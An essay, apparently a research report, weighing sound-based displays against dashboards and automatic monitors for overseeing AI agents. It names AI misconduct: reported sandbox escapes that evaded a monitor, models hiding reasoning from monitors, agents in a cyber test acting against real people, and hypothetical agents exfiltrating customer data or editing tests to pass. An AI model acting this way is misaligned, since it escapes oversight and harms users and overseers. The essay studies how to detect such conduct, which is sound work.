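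Each tone lasted half a second, with a gap of 0.4 seconds before the next, so a full round took five seconds. A round played whenever a patient's status changed, or after 30 seconds without a change. Listeners could identify a patient from the tone's position in the sequence, so they didn't have to learn six different timbres.

Thirteen nursing students monitored the patients while carrying out a separate patient assessment on a computer. They did this with ordinary alarms, with alarms plus a small head-worn screen, and with the screen plus the sequence of tones. The simulation sometimes paused so the students could answer questions, such as which patient had the lowest oxygen level.

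In the first of three sessions, students answered more questions correctly with the screen and tones than with either of the other arrangements. The screen with ordinary alarms was no better than alarms alone. Pascale suggests that the tones prompted students to look at the screen when something changed, whereas repeated alarms made it hard to tell a new problem from an old one. The advantage disappeared in later sessions as students improved with the other arrangements.

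The published version, *The Impact of Head-Worn Displays on Strategic Alarm Management and Situation Awareness* (Pascale, Sanderson and colleagues, 2019), differs slightly. It reports that students answered 18.9% more accurately overall with a head-worn screen than with alarms alone, and that the effect was significant in two of the three sessions. Neither result is very secure, because the study had only 13 students. It's also unclear how well the tones would work without a screen, because only three of the ten example questions could be answered from the tones alone.

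Other research also favours combining sound with a screen. *Augmenting Critical Care Patient Monitoring Using Wearable Technology* (Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues, 2021) reviews an experiment by Klueber and colleagues in which 57 students identified patients' conditions using a head-worn screen, speeded-up speech, or both. Students identified the conditions better with the screen than with speech alone. But when they also had to do precise work on a computer, those with both screen and speech did that work better than those with only the screen.

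Sending alarms directly to a busy person can greatly increase how many they notice. In a study by Schlosser and colleagues, also in the review, eight anaesthetists each monitored six patients for three hours with a headset and three hours without. The headset showed vital signs and reproduced the patients' alarms. The anaesthetists detected 66.7% of alarms with it and 7.1% without it, although they found the alarms distracting during work that needed concentration. This supports the idea behind tools like PeonPing, since a developer working in another window can miss an agent's notification much as an anaesthetist in another room can miss a patient's alarm.

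### An example with six agents

Suppose a developer wears headphones and supervises six agents. Each agent has its own place and timbre.

| Agent's task | Place | Timbre |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a login bug | Far left | Marimba |
| Write tests | Left | Clarinet |
| Update the documentation | Just left of centre | Harp |
| Speed up the database | Just right of centre | Trumpet |
| Redesign a web page | Right | Violin |
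| Repair the release script | Far right | Organ |

The display plays one note for an ordinary action, two falling notes for an error, and, for a request for approval, two rising notes that repeat until the developer answers. The developer therefore has to learn six instruments and three patterns instead of 18 unrelated sounds.

Whether anyone can follow this depends on how often the sounds play. Assume that each sound lasts 0.3 seconds and the agents act at random times. A sound then overlaps another agent's sound if the two start within 0.3 seconds of each other, in either order. With five other agents, the chance of this is

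1 − e^(−5 × 0.6 / T)

where T is the average number of seconds between one agent's sounds.

| Average time between one agent's sounds | Sounds per minute from all six | Chance of overlap |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 second | 360 | 95% |
| 5 seconds | 72 | 45% |
| 30 seconds | 12 | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 1.2 | 1% |

If each agent acts every five seconds, nearly half the notes overlap. Since people can reliably count only about three voices at once, the developer would hear a general patter and might notice that the marimba was playing more than usual. If each agent acts every second, the notes blur together.

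Limiting the number of sounds would make the display calmer but less complete. If claude-sfx's limit of eight sounds in ten seconds applied to the whole group of agents, it would drop at least a third of the sounds at 72 a minute and 87% at 360. A designer should apply such a limit only to ordinary actions, so that a burst of file searches can't silence a request for approval.

Errors need filtering too. If each agent made one error every five minutes, the developer would hear 72 error sounds an hour. Most would need no response, because coding agents often fix the code themselves after a test fails. The display could play the two falling notes only when an agent fails three times in a row.

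Requests for approval do need a response. If each agent asks every 20 minutes, the developer gets 18 requests an hour, which take 18 minutes to answer at one minute each. If each agent asks every five minutes, the developer gets 72 requests an hour, which would take 72 minutes. The queue would keep growing however clear the sounds were, and the developer would be tempted to approve requests without reading them.

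Pascale's sequence could limit the amount of sound. Every 30 seconds, each agent could play one tone for its most serious event since the last round. A request for approval would start a new round immediately. Apart from those extra rounds, the display would play for five seconds in every 30, however busy the agents were. The developer would lose the rhythm of each agent's work but would have a better chance of knowing which agent needed help, so this seems a better starting point than playing every action.

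### When harmful and harmless actions sound the same

Suppose the agent that writes tests runs a command to start them, then another that uploads customer records to a stranger's server. Both commands use the Bash tool, so the developer hears the same clarinet note twice. If the upload needs approval, the developer hears the same two rising notes as for a harmless request, and has to read the request to catch the problem.

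A more detailed set of sounds helps only a little. In claude-sfx, a few commands have their own sounds, such as the one for sending code to a shared repository, but most others share the same burst of noise.

A script that examines the full command could play a distinct sound for a dangerous upload, but it could also block the upload, which is safer than relying on someone to react in time. One of Anthropic's example hooks blocks a command that deletes folders, although the company recommends its permission system over hooks for strict limits. Sound may be more useful for actions that are too common to block but still worth knowing about, such as contacting a website for the first time.

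Dishonest edits are harder to catch by ear. If the agent assigned to the login bug changed the test instead of fixing the code, Radio Agent could still play the warm chord for success. An agent that reported it couldn't fix the bug, meanwhile, might trigger the dissonant tone for failure.

The developer might not check the code afterwards. In *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), a study of people programming with AI, participants using an agent looked at the running app in 83% of their work cycles, compared with 47% when they used non-agentic AI. Their most common pattern was to go straight from the prompt to the app, skipping the AI's output and the code. If the login bug appeared only occasionally, the app would probably look fine.

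Sound is more likely to reveal misbehaviour that changes the pattern of events, such as when an agent that had finished its task starts making sounds again. If different actions had different sounds, the developer might also notice the documentation agent running commands when it normally only read and edited files. The same commands would be normal for the agent repairing the release script, so the developer would need to recognise both the agent and the action. Giving each agent its own sound could help with this, but the developer would still have to learn what is normal for all six.

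## How does sound compare with dashboards and automatic monitors?

A developer who can't follow six agents by ear can instead look at a dashboard, or use a program that checks the agents and alerts the developer only when it detects something suspicious. Many experiments have compared hearing with sight, often on the same task. Comparisons with automatic monitors are mostly indirect, because nobody has tested a listener and a monitor on the same AI runs.

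### The same task by ear and by eye

Navies have long been interested in this question because sonar can present the same underwater signal through headphones or on a screen. Craig, Colquhoun and Corcoran (1976), in *Combining evidence presented simultaneously to the eye and the ear*, tested 18 enlisted men on a simplified watchkeeping task. Every three seconds the men heard a tone, saw a lamp light up, or got both at once. The signal normally lasted 0.6 seconds, and they had to press a key when it lasted 0.7, which happened one time in 20. Each man did 12 one-hour sessions, with 20 minutes on each of the three displays.

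| | By ear | By eye | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long signals detected | 53% | 40% | 60% |
| Normal signals wrongly reported | 4.5% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Average reaction time | 0.75 s | 0.79 s | 0.72 s |

The men detected the most signals with both displays, but they also raised more false alarms than by ear alone. Their sensitivity score, d′, which accounts for both detections and false alarms, was 1.41 by eye, 1.85 by ear and 1.95 with both displays. The last two scores did not differ significantly, so adding the lamp to the tone may mainly have made the men more willing to press the key. Even with both displays, a typical 20-minute period produced about 12 correct reports and 20 false ones.

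Colquhoun (1975) found that a display combining sound and visuals worked best in long, repeated sessions with real sonar sounds. But the visual display was simulated, and the participants came from various naval jobs. *Detection and Recognition Performance of Sonar Operators in a Multimodal Task* (Kobus, Russotti and colleagues, 1985) tested nine highly trained operators on real displays. Each of five targets started too faint to detect and slowly grew stronger. Operators took an average of 157 seconds to detect a target by ear, 208 by eye and 160 with both, although with so few people these differences could be due to chance.

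Whether operators did better with the visual or the auditory display depended on the target. The hardest target to see was one of the easiest to hear, and vice versa. With both displays, operators did about as well on each target as they did with the better single display. This is a good reason for an overseer who doesn't know what form misconduct will take to have both.

In other tasks, it makes no difference whether people listen or look. *Radiation search and detection by ear and by eye* (1987) compared a sound, a visual display and a combination of the two for reporting radiation levels. People detected radiation equally well with all three.

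### Finding a dip in a star's brightness

People did much better by sight than by sound in two experiments with astronomical data. In *Evaluating the efficacy of sonification for signal detection*, participants counted the dips in simulated recordings of a star's brightness, of the kind a planet causes when it passes in front. They received each recording as a plot, a sonification or both, with different amounts of random noise. Of the 192 responses, 118 came from people who rated themselves experts in both astronomy and data analysis.

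| Group and noise level | By ear | Plot | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts, moderate noise | 26% | 70% | 60% |
| Non-experts, moderate noise | 25% | 38% | 24% |
| Experts, little noise | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Non-experts, little noise | 85% | 92% | 83% |

The figures are the share of recordings with one or two dips in which people counted the dips correctly. When there was little noise, almost anyone could hear the dips. With moderate noise, experts did far better with a plot than with sound alone, and adding sound to the plot did not help. When listening without a plot, experts also reported dips in 12% of the recordings that had none, compared with about 4% when they could see a plot.

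The researchers suggest that experts did better by eye because they had years of practice with plots and almost none with sound. The results for non-experts fit this explanation, but each of those percentages comes from only 12 to 25 answers.

Guiotto Nai Fovino, Zanella and Grassi (2024), in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of sonification for time series data exploration*, give a reason to doubt that professional training fully explains the advantage of plots. They tested 23 astronomers and 35 other people on 160 recordings, half of which contained a dip. The sonifications used pitch, note length, or both. People detected dips better with plots than with sound at every noise level, and the size of this advantage did not differ significantly between the two groups. However, most people have seen many graphs at school, so even the non-astronomers had more practice with plots than with sonification.

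Looking and listening also led to different mistakes. When a dip was faint, people looking at a plot rarely claimed to see one, while astronomers who listened tended to answer "yes" in almost all conditions. An overseer with that tendency would raise many false alarms, because misconduct is rare.

### When does each sense do better?

Much of the disagreement between these studies seems to come from the type of pattern they tested. People judged how long a signal lasted better by ear, and medical students recognised the rhythm of a seizure better that way too. People found a single broad dip in noisy data better by eye, perhaps because a viewer can see the whole curve at once, whereas a listener has to remember the earlier notes. An agent that keeps retrying a command is more like a rhythm, so it may be easier to hear, but a deception score that rises slightly for ten minutes is more like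 a dip, and an overseer would probably spot it more easily on a plot.

Listening may help people on long watches even when sounds are no easier to detect than visual signals. *Effects of sensory modality and task duration on performance, workload, and stress* describes a vigilance experiment in which the visual and auditory signals were equally hard to detect when people were alerted to them. During the watch, people were still more accurate by ear. Stress rose over time with both displays, but only listeners showed signs of recovery towards the end.

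Hearing may also cope better with uncertainty. Doll and Hanna (1989), in *Enhanced detection with bimodal sonar displays*, measured how strong a signal had to be for people to detect it in noise. Being less sure which signal to expect hurt detection by eye more than by ear. This is encouraging because an overseer will usually be unsure what to expect. But the signals were simple tones, and unfamiliar misconduct may differ from normal behaviour in much less obvious ways.

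### Do sight and hearing use separate attention?

In the 1980s the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed *multiple resource theory*, which holds that people have several partly separate supplies of attention. Two tasks interfere less if they draw on different supplies. The theory distinguishes:

- seeing from hearing
- words from spatial information
- perceiving and thinking from choosing and making a response

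This theory predicts that a person can read code more easily while listening to a tone than while watching a second screen. It also predicts that spoken announcements will disturb a reader more than tones will, because speech and code both involve language. That is a reason to use tones for routine updates and speech only for events that deserve an interruption.

The theory has limits, some of which Wickens pointed out. Combining sight with hearing may help partly because it saves people from looking back and forth between two visual tasks, rather than because of how attention works. When experimenters put the two displays close together, the advantage of using sound often shrinks or disappears. Sound helps an overseer whatever the reason, but if the benefit comes from less looking back and forth, a small status light beside the code might work as well.

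Sound can also pull attention away from the main task. A person can finish reading a line before glancing at a light, but a sudden noise interrupts at once. This is useful for a serious warning but a nuisance for anything else.

People use the same reasoning and memory for what they hear and what they see. When an overseer interprets a rising tone and decides how to respond, that can compete with reviewing code. The idea that hearing and sight have separate supplies of attention also can't explain why pilots in windshear failed to notice a loud alarm.

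In Craig and colleagues' study, the men detected 60% of the long signals with both displays. If sight and hearing had been independent, they would have detected 1 − (1 − 0.53)(1 − 0.40), or about 72%. They probably missed many of the same signals by eye and by ear, as would happen if their minds wandered. Adding sound to a dashboard therefore gives less protection than two separate observers would.

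### What a dashboard can do that sound can't

A dashboard can show past data at a glance. Each plot in the 2024 star experiment showed 80 measurements at once, while each sonification took about 20 seconds to play. An overseer comparing 100 such recordings by ear would need about 33 minutes to hear each one once.

The sonar screen that Kobus and colleagues used showed the latest 16 seconds of data. After detecting a target, operators took another 17 seconds on average to identify it by eye, compared with 32 seconds by ear. The visible history may have helped, but operators also detected targets later by eye than by ear, when the signal was stronger and easier to identify.

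A dashboard can also show exact values, such as a probe score of 0.83, which listeners can't reliably read from pitch. And it can show many items side by side, such as 50 agents and the last action of each, because the eye sees spatial detail far more finely than the ear locates sounds. *Auditory Visual Interactions* notes that the eye can pick out details about a thirtieth of a degree across.

Search matters most after something has gone wrong. Listeners can't search sound directly, so they have to search the log first and then play the section around the result.

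A log also gives colleagues a time and a command to check. A listener's report that the sound got harsher about halfway through is a poor basis for shutting down a customer's agent.

A dashboard only works while someone is looking at it. None of these comparisons applies to blind overseers. The 2022 star study was meant to include people with impaired vision, but too few took part for analysis.

### What do automatic monitors detect?

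*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how AI companies monitor the agents they use internally. An automatic monitor flags parts of the transcripts, and human reviewers judge what it flags.

How well this works depends on what the monitor can read. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested this at OpenAI with tasks where they could establish what the agent had done. In one, they gave agents an impossible programming problem, so any agent that passed the tests must have cheated. They scored each monitor with

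sensitivity × specificity

A perfect monitor scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.25. The monitor in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would score 0.86. The medical students who listened for seizures would score about 0.65.

The monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, did only moderately well when given just the agents' actions and final answers. It did much better when given just their written reasoning, and generally best when given everything. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues conclude that most models are "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable".

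This weakens the case for sonified agent events, because they carry even less information than the action log. If a capable model struggles to recognise misconduct from the full text of every command, a person is unlikely to recognise it from clicks and taps. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also lists unapproved strategies among the things monitoring should detect, and an agent could carry one out using only actions that produce ordinary sounds.

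Activation monitors can do very well on a specific question. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, asked four open models to judge whether people in anecdotes had behaved badly. Sometimes the user hinted at an answer, and a monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's verdict. Trained monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.64 to 0.80 for untrained ones.

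The researchers also trained monitors that could not use the original activations and relied on the model processing the same conversation again, in a different format or with an extra instruction. These monitors did almost as well, and using the original activations improved the AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. The original activations helped more when rewording the prompt changed the model's behaviour.

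So for this kind of flattery, a monitor could get nearly all the information it needed from the text. The models gave one-word answers without written reasoning, so the result may not hold for longer tasks. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that sonified activations will reveal much that the text doesn't.

Probes are weaker when developers lack labelled examples, as they do for misconduct that nobody has seen before. Tillman and Mossing found that probes could do substantially better than asking a model whether a text was harmful, but only with enough labelled training data.

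### Are automatic monitors getting worse?

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

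According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, though they found it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Both abilities give a monitor that reads the reasoning less information.

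In another test, AISI asked models to break out of a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can do. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

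These results strengthen the case for finding additional ways to monitor AI systems. They support listening to agent events much less, because the monitor missed these escapes even though it had access to the actions. If written reasoning becomes less informative, activations become more important, because a model still has to compute whatever it doesn't write down. The first response would be to train better probes, and a sonification would have to reveal something those probes missed to be useful.

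### Agents act faster than people respond

A listener needs time to notice a sound, understand it and act. The table lists average times from several experiments alongside two assumed speeds for an AI agent, 50 tokens per second and one action per second (a busy pace).

| What the person did | Time | Tokens meanwhile | Actions meanwhile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pressed a key after a slightly long tone | 0.75 s | 38 | 1 |
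| Noticed an attack that flooded a network | 2.4 s | 120 | 2 |
| Corrected a drone that had drifted off course | 8 s | 400 | 8 |
| Identified a sonar target after hearing it | 32 s | 1,600 | 32 |

The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, and all the participants were expecting a signal. An overseer who was reading something else would probably take longer to react, and would then have to open the log before deciding what to do.

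Deleting a database can take a single command, and however good the display is, a listener will hear it too late to stop it. A program can hold the command until someone approves it, or stop a request before the next token, as Khatri's library does. Once the agent is waiting, a slow human response delays the work but doesn't endanger the data.

People have a better chance of stopping misconduct that continues for a while. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents in a cyber test went outside their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI has since added real-time monitoring to its tests. A sound could help bring a person to such an incident within a minute, but the simplest design would have the real-time monitor trigger it.

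### If a score is good enough to play, why not use a threshold?

If a probe's score is accurate enough that a rising tone reliably means trouble, a program could raise an alert whenever the score passed a certain value. The program could also follow a subtler rule that a listener might use, such as three spikes in a minute or a steady climb over ten seconds. It would apply the rule consistently at any hour, and engineers could test it on old runs before relying on it. If the score is too inaccurate for a program to use, playing it as a tone won't make it more accurate.

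A program can also cover far more runs than a listener can. The company in the earlier example had 10,000 runs a week. If each lasted an hour and a listener could follow six at once for 40 hours a week, the company would need about 42 listeners to hear every run. The automatic monitor missed two cases of misconduct a week. One listener who heard 240 of the unflagged runs, chosen at random, each week would hear one of those cases about once every 20 weeks, and might not notice it.

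This argument seems to rule out playing a single probe score to someone whose only job is to say when it is too high. A tone could still keep a busy person aware of how things are going, and people could still interpret what a monitor flags, as the clinicians did with newborns' EEGs.

Supporters of sonification can reply that people notice patterns nobody has written a rule for. The 2022 star study cites a problem on the Voyager 2 space probe. A characteristic sound in the data gave researchers a clue, and they traced the problem to collisions with tiny charged particles. In another case, listening helped researchers find a better chemical marker for identifying types of solar wind. Neither discovery came from a controlled comparison, so it's unclear whether a plot or a program would have led to the same result. Such accounts also rarely mention failed attempts.

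Experiments only partly support sonification. Untrained listeners heard most of the simulated network attacks, but software had already marked the unfamiliar addresses for them. This shows that programs can detect unusual activity without a rule for each kind of misconduct, so a listener has to outperform these programs as well as a fixed threshold.

A display can also lose the pattern when it converts a model's activations into something people can understand. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied systems that translate activations into English explanations. In one test, a hint in the prompt sometimes caused the model's answer. A simple probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned it, and monitors that read them recovered little of the missing information. Those monitors were programs, not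 people, and sound may keep information that a written explanation leaves out.

Even if a listener finds a new pattern, engineers can usually build a detector for it, so nobody has to listen for it again. Human listening therefore makes more sense for exploring recordings than for continuous monitoring. Researchers could focus on runs that an automatic monitor scored as borderline, which are probably more likely to contain missed misconduct than random runs. The measure of success would be how much misconduct listeners found that the best available programs missed at the same false-alarm rate.

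### Which display suits which task?

These recommendations rest on evidence from other fields, since nobody has compared the displays on AI misconduct.

| Task | Best-supported display | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Live alerts | Automatic monitor that can pause the agent, with a short sound and a link to the log | Software can act before the next token, and a sound can reach someone who isn't looking at the screen |
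| Background awareness | Dashboard plus one quiet continuous sound | Sound sped up responses to drifting drones and a simulated heart attack, but results for networks and industrial processes are mixed |
| Exploring recordings | Plots and anomaly detectors first, with sound as an extra | Plots were better for faint dips in noisy data, while sound may reveal rhythms and has helped with a few discoveries |
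| Investigating an incident | Searchable log and dashboard | Investigators need exact values, the order of events and evidence that others can check |

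## Where would an auditory display mislead an overseer?

An overseer with a dashboard and one quiet continuous sound could still reach the wrong conclusion because of errors in the data, the design of the sound, or their own judgement.

### A wrong score sounds like a right one

A probe sometimes gives an honest run a deception score of 0.9. The tone then rises exactly as it would during real deception, and the overseer can't hear the difference. A model's internal states may also shift when someone is watching it, so a probe that worked well in testing may do worse in use.

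Hospital monitors have a similar problem. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm recorded over a month in five intensive care units in San Francisco. In one case, a monitor raised an alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, when the patient was probably brushing their teeth or making a similar movement. The regular movement made six of the seven ECG signals look like this rhythm. The seventh showed a normal heartbeat, but it wasn't one of the two signals displayed on the bedside screen. Fratangelo and colleagues report that people listening to sonified brain waves also have trouble telling artifacts and rhythmic movements from seizures.

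The best remedy is a second measurement that doesn't share the first one's errors. Adding a screen may not be enough. In *M2EEG-VR*, Creed, Pampana and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people, 16 of them new to EEG, to check ten recordings from newborns for seizures using a virtual-reality headset. On average, they judged 7.6 recordings correctly when they could both see and hear the data, more than with either alone. The researchers call this result preliminary, and they used only recordings on which three experts had agreed. But an AI controlled the sound's playback speed, as described earlier, and an AI's seizure probabilities also determined the colours on a model of the brain. If the AI missed a seizure, both the sound and the image could be misleading.

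For an AI agent, the second measurement could come from an automatic monitor that reads the action log instead of the activations. The display could also play a distinct sound when the activations are unlike anything in the probe's training data, to warn the overseer not to rely on the score. This sound would not warn of the probe's confident mistakes on familiar inputs.

### Random data can sound orderly

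*The Well-tempered Compiler?* (2013) recounts how the composer John Cage wrote *Music of Changes* (1952) by tossing coins and mapping the results to pitch, duration, loudness and timbre. *A Strata-based Approach to Discussing Artistic Data Sonification* (Mardakheh and Wilson, 2021) describes a category of artistic work that uses data only to produce new sounds, so the data could just as well be random or invalid. An overseer, by contrast, needs a sound that is only as orderly as the data.

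Fitting an auditory display to a musical scale can mislead an overseer. The pentatonic scale, which Loui and colleagues used for EEG, has no two notes a semitone apart, so its notes rarely clash, whatever order they come in. If a designer rounded the probe's two-octave tone to this scale, only 11 notes would remain, every score from 0.44 to 0.54 would produce the same note, and random scores would sound like a pleasant, aimless tune.

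Smoothing also creates false patterns in random scores. If the moving average described earlier has a weight of 0.1, each smoothed value has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before. The pitch therefore drifts up and down, and a listener could easily mistake a rise for growing risk.

Overseers who grew up with different music may also disagree about which notes sound wrong. *SoniMet* (2026), which presents a tool for sonifying researchers' publication records, notes that a traditional Western scale brings cultural biases into the interpretation.

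On the other side, *The Well-tempered Compiler?* makes the good argument that people who know the rules of tonal music readily notice a tiny change that breaks them. For example, lowering one note of a major chord by a semitone makes the chord minor, which many listeners would hear at once. The network experiment in which dissonant notes marked unfamiliar addresses supports this argument. But the argument holds only if the data can produce a wrong note, and rounding every pitch to the scale prevents that. A designer should therefore leave the probe's pitch unrounded and use dissonance only for events that a written rule has marked as unusual.

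### Harsh and soothing sounds

Timbre can influence an overseer's feelings before they have weighed any evidence. One of the melanoma displays used a sound that ranged from good to bad, so its designers had already decided how listeners should feel about each score. If the classifier's score was wrong, the sound gave listeners a misleading feeling too.

Designers can't easily avoid this by choosing a neutral sound, because people disagree about what sounds neutral. In *Sounds Uncertain*, Dutt, Vriend and colleagues (2026) gave 21 people a chart of German temperatures, with records from 1881 to 2024 and forecasts to 2100. Each person used buttons and sliders to design a neutral sound for the records and an uncertain one for the forecasts, and explained their choices aloud.

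| Aim | Approach | Typical sound |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Clear | Plain electronic tone, few effects |
| Neutral | Relaxing | Background noise, like rain |
| Uncertain | Wavy | Regular swelling and fading of the volume |
| Uncertain | Ominous | Low and loud, as in a horror film |

White noise appeared in both neutral and uncertain designs. Some people found it comforting, while others found it eerie or disturbing. Dutt and colleagues suggest avoiding it because listeners could misread it. The wavy effect is a more promising way to mark a doubtful probe score, although one participant found it so funny that they laughed.

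The study only generates hypotheses. The participants were aged 23 to 32, and no other listeners checked whether their sounds conveyed the intended feeling. The topic also affected the designs. For example, one participant wanted the forecasts to sound negative because of climate change.

For oversight, a relaxing "neutral" sound is the most worrying kind. A low deception score means that one probe has found little evidence of deception, but gentle rain may suggest that everything is fine. A company can measure this effect by playing the same runs to two groups, one with a harsh timbre and one with a soft timbre. If people flag 30% of ordinary runs with the harsh timbre and only 15% with the soft one, the difference comes from the timbre.

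### Can listeners tell real data from shuffled data?

A simple test can show whether people hear anything of the data at all:

1. Take the scores from a real run and make a copy with the same scores in random order.
2. Put both versions through the same smoothing, scaling and instruments.
3. Play them one after the other, in either order, and ask which is real.
4. Repeat this with 20 different runs.

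A listener who is guessing will get about ten right, and 15 or more only about 2% of the time. The shuffling has to come before the smoothing, or listeners will recognize the shuffled version by its jagged sound. Some programs already make the fake version easy to produce. *LLM Forest Orchestra*, for example, has a mode for made-up data.

If people fail the test, the designer should let them practise and then test them again. Listeners in Loui's study couldn't tell seizures from normal brain activity until they had heard labelled examples.

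Passing the test doesn't prove much about oversight, because harmless runs have an order too. An agent usually reads files, then edits them, then runs tests, and a listener who recognises that order may still not know whether the edits were honest. A harder version of the test uses two real runs on similar tasks. The listener reads the log of one run, then hears both runs and picks the one that matches. People who can do this are hearing something specific to the run. Researchers would still need the experiment proposed earlier, with honest and deceptive runs, to learn whether listeners can hear misconduct.

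### What does silence mean?

When a display goes quiet, the agents may be behaving well, there may be no agents running, or the display may have failed. An overseer who assumes the agents are behaving well could miss hours of activity.

Silence from some hospital monitors is ambiguous in the same way, because it can mean either a healthy patient or a deteriorating signal. In the units that Drew and colleagues studied, when the heart signal was noisy, the monitor silently displayed the word "Artifact". This happened 538,277 times in the month. If the noise continued, the monitor stopped checking for any abnormal heart rhythms, including fatal ones, and only then gave an audible warning.

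The remedy is a steady background sound, like the tick suggested earlier, with a different version for times when no agent is running.

| State | What the overseer hears |
|---|---|
| Agents running and data arriving | Soft tick every two seconds |
| No agents running | Lower tick every ten seconds |
| Part of the display has failed | Ticks stop, then a new warning sound begins |

The tick has to depend on the data, because a tick driven by the synthesizer's own clock would continue after the probe crashed. The program that reads the model can send a numbered message through every stage of the display, including the probe. The synthesizer ticks only when it receives a new number, so the listener won't mistake a frozen score for a live one.

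The separate program that watches for missing data can start the warning after three missed ticks, or about six seconds while agents are running. It should also send the warning to a screen or phone, in case somebody has unplugged the headphones. At the start of a shift, the overseer can play a recorded run with a known high score through the whole system and check that the expected sound comes out.

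If a display reports every small fault of its own, the overseer will soon stop paying attention to those reports. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted alarms in three Swedish hospitals for two months. About 85% were technical alarms, which sound when the monitor can't read a vital sign, often because of something like a loose electrode. A display for AI agents should therefore tolerate a gap of a second or two before reporting that it has failed.

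### Nine real cases and 2,200 false alarms

Even if a display works as intended, most alarms will be false if misconduct is rare. The clinicians who listened to newborns' EEGs had a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.78. If an overseer did equally well with 10,000 episodes of agent activity, ten of which involved misconduct, they would correctly flag about nine episodes and raise about 2,200 false alarms.

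- Real cases caught: 10 × 0.89 = 8.9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.22 = 2,198
- Precision: 8.9 / (8.9 + 2,198) = 0.4%

The overseer would catch about nine of the ten bad episodes, but only about one alarm in 250 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take 184 hours.

For half the alarms to be real, there could be only 8.9 false ones:

9,990 × (1 − specificity) = 8.9

This gives a specificity of 99.91%, which means the overseer could wrongly flag only about one in 1,120 normal episodes. The clinicians wrongly flagged more than one in five.

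Additional checks can help. The table assumes that a case counts as an alarm only if every check flags it, and that the checks err independently. The automatic monitor has the same sensitivity (90%) and specificity (95%) as in the earlier example.

| Arrangement | Real cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One listener hears everything | 8.9 | 2,198 | 0.4% |
| Two listeners must agree | 7.9 | 484 | 1.6% |
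| Automatic monitor first, then one listener | 8.0 | 110 | 6.8% |
| Five listeners must agree | 5.6 | 5.1 | 52% |

Using the automatic monitor first is clearly the best of these options for most companies, because it removes most of the false alarms and needs only one listener. Requiring five listeners to agree would make about half the alarms real, but would miss more than four of the ten bad episodes. The real figures would be worse because the checks wouldn't be fully independent. Several listeners would probably find the same harmless runs suspicious.

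A company can also decide in advance how many alarms its staff can handle. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper about AI in critical care, recommends agreeing on this limit, or alert budget, before training the model. In its example, a model scores each of 20 patients six times a day and raises an alert for 5% of the scores, which makes six alerts a day. If only 20% are useful, about five of the six are not. For a unit that accepts at most two alerts a day, with at least one in three useful, the model can raise alerts for no more than 1.7% of the scores.

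The same reasoning applies to agents. If overseers can properly investigate only 50 of the 10,000 episodes, the threshold should flag no more than 0.5% of them. Even if those 50 alarms included all ten cases of misconduct, 80% would be false, so overseers should know from the start that most alarms will be false.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

People who hear too many false or unimportant alarms start to ignore them, which hospital researchers call *alarm fatigue*. In 2010, a patient died at an American medical centre after several alarms sounded for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

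Drew and colleagues counted 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients over 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, which is quickly fatal, to 97% for an unusually slow rhythm.

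A true alarm may not need a response either. After the researchers excluded one patient whose implanted device was already treating the problem, 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia were genuine, but only 12 of the episodes lasted the 30 seconds that would call for treatment. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of intensive care research, cites estimates that 72% to 99% of alarms in earlier studies, and up to 94% in newer reviews, were irrelevant or needed no action. These figures include true but unimportant alarms, so they aren't directly comparable with Drew's 88.8%.

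In the Swedish study, alarms sounded every 30 seconds on average in the two larger hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most serious alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less serious ones. Fifty extra alarms in an hour added about ten seconds to the response to less serious alarms, but less than half a second for the most serious ones. One nurse compared the situation to "the boy who cried wolf", though the hospitals couldn't measure how many alarms were false.

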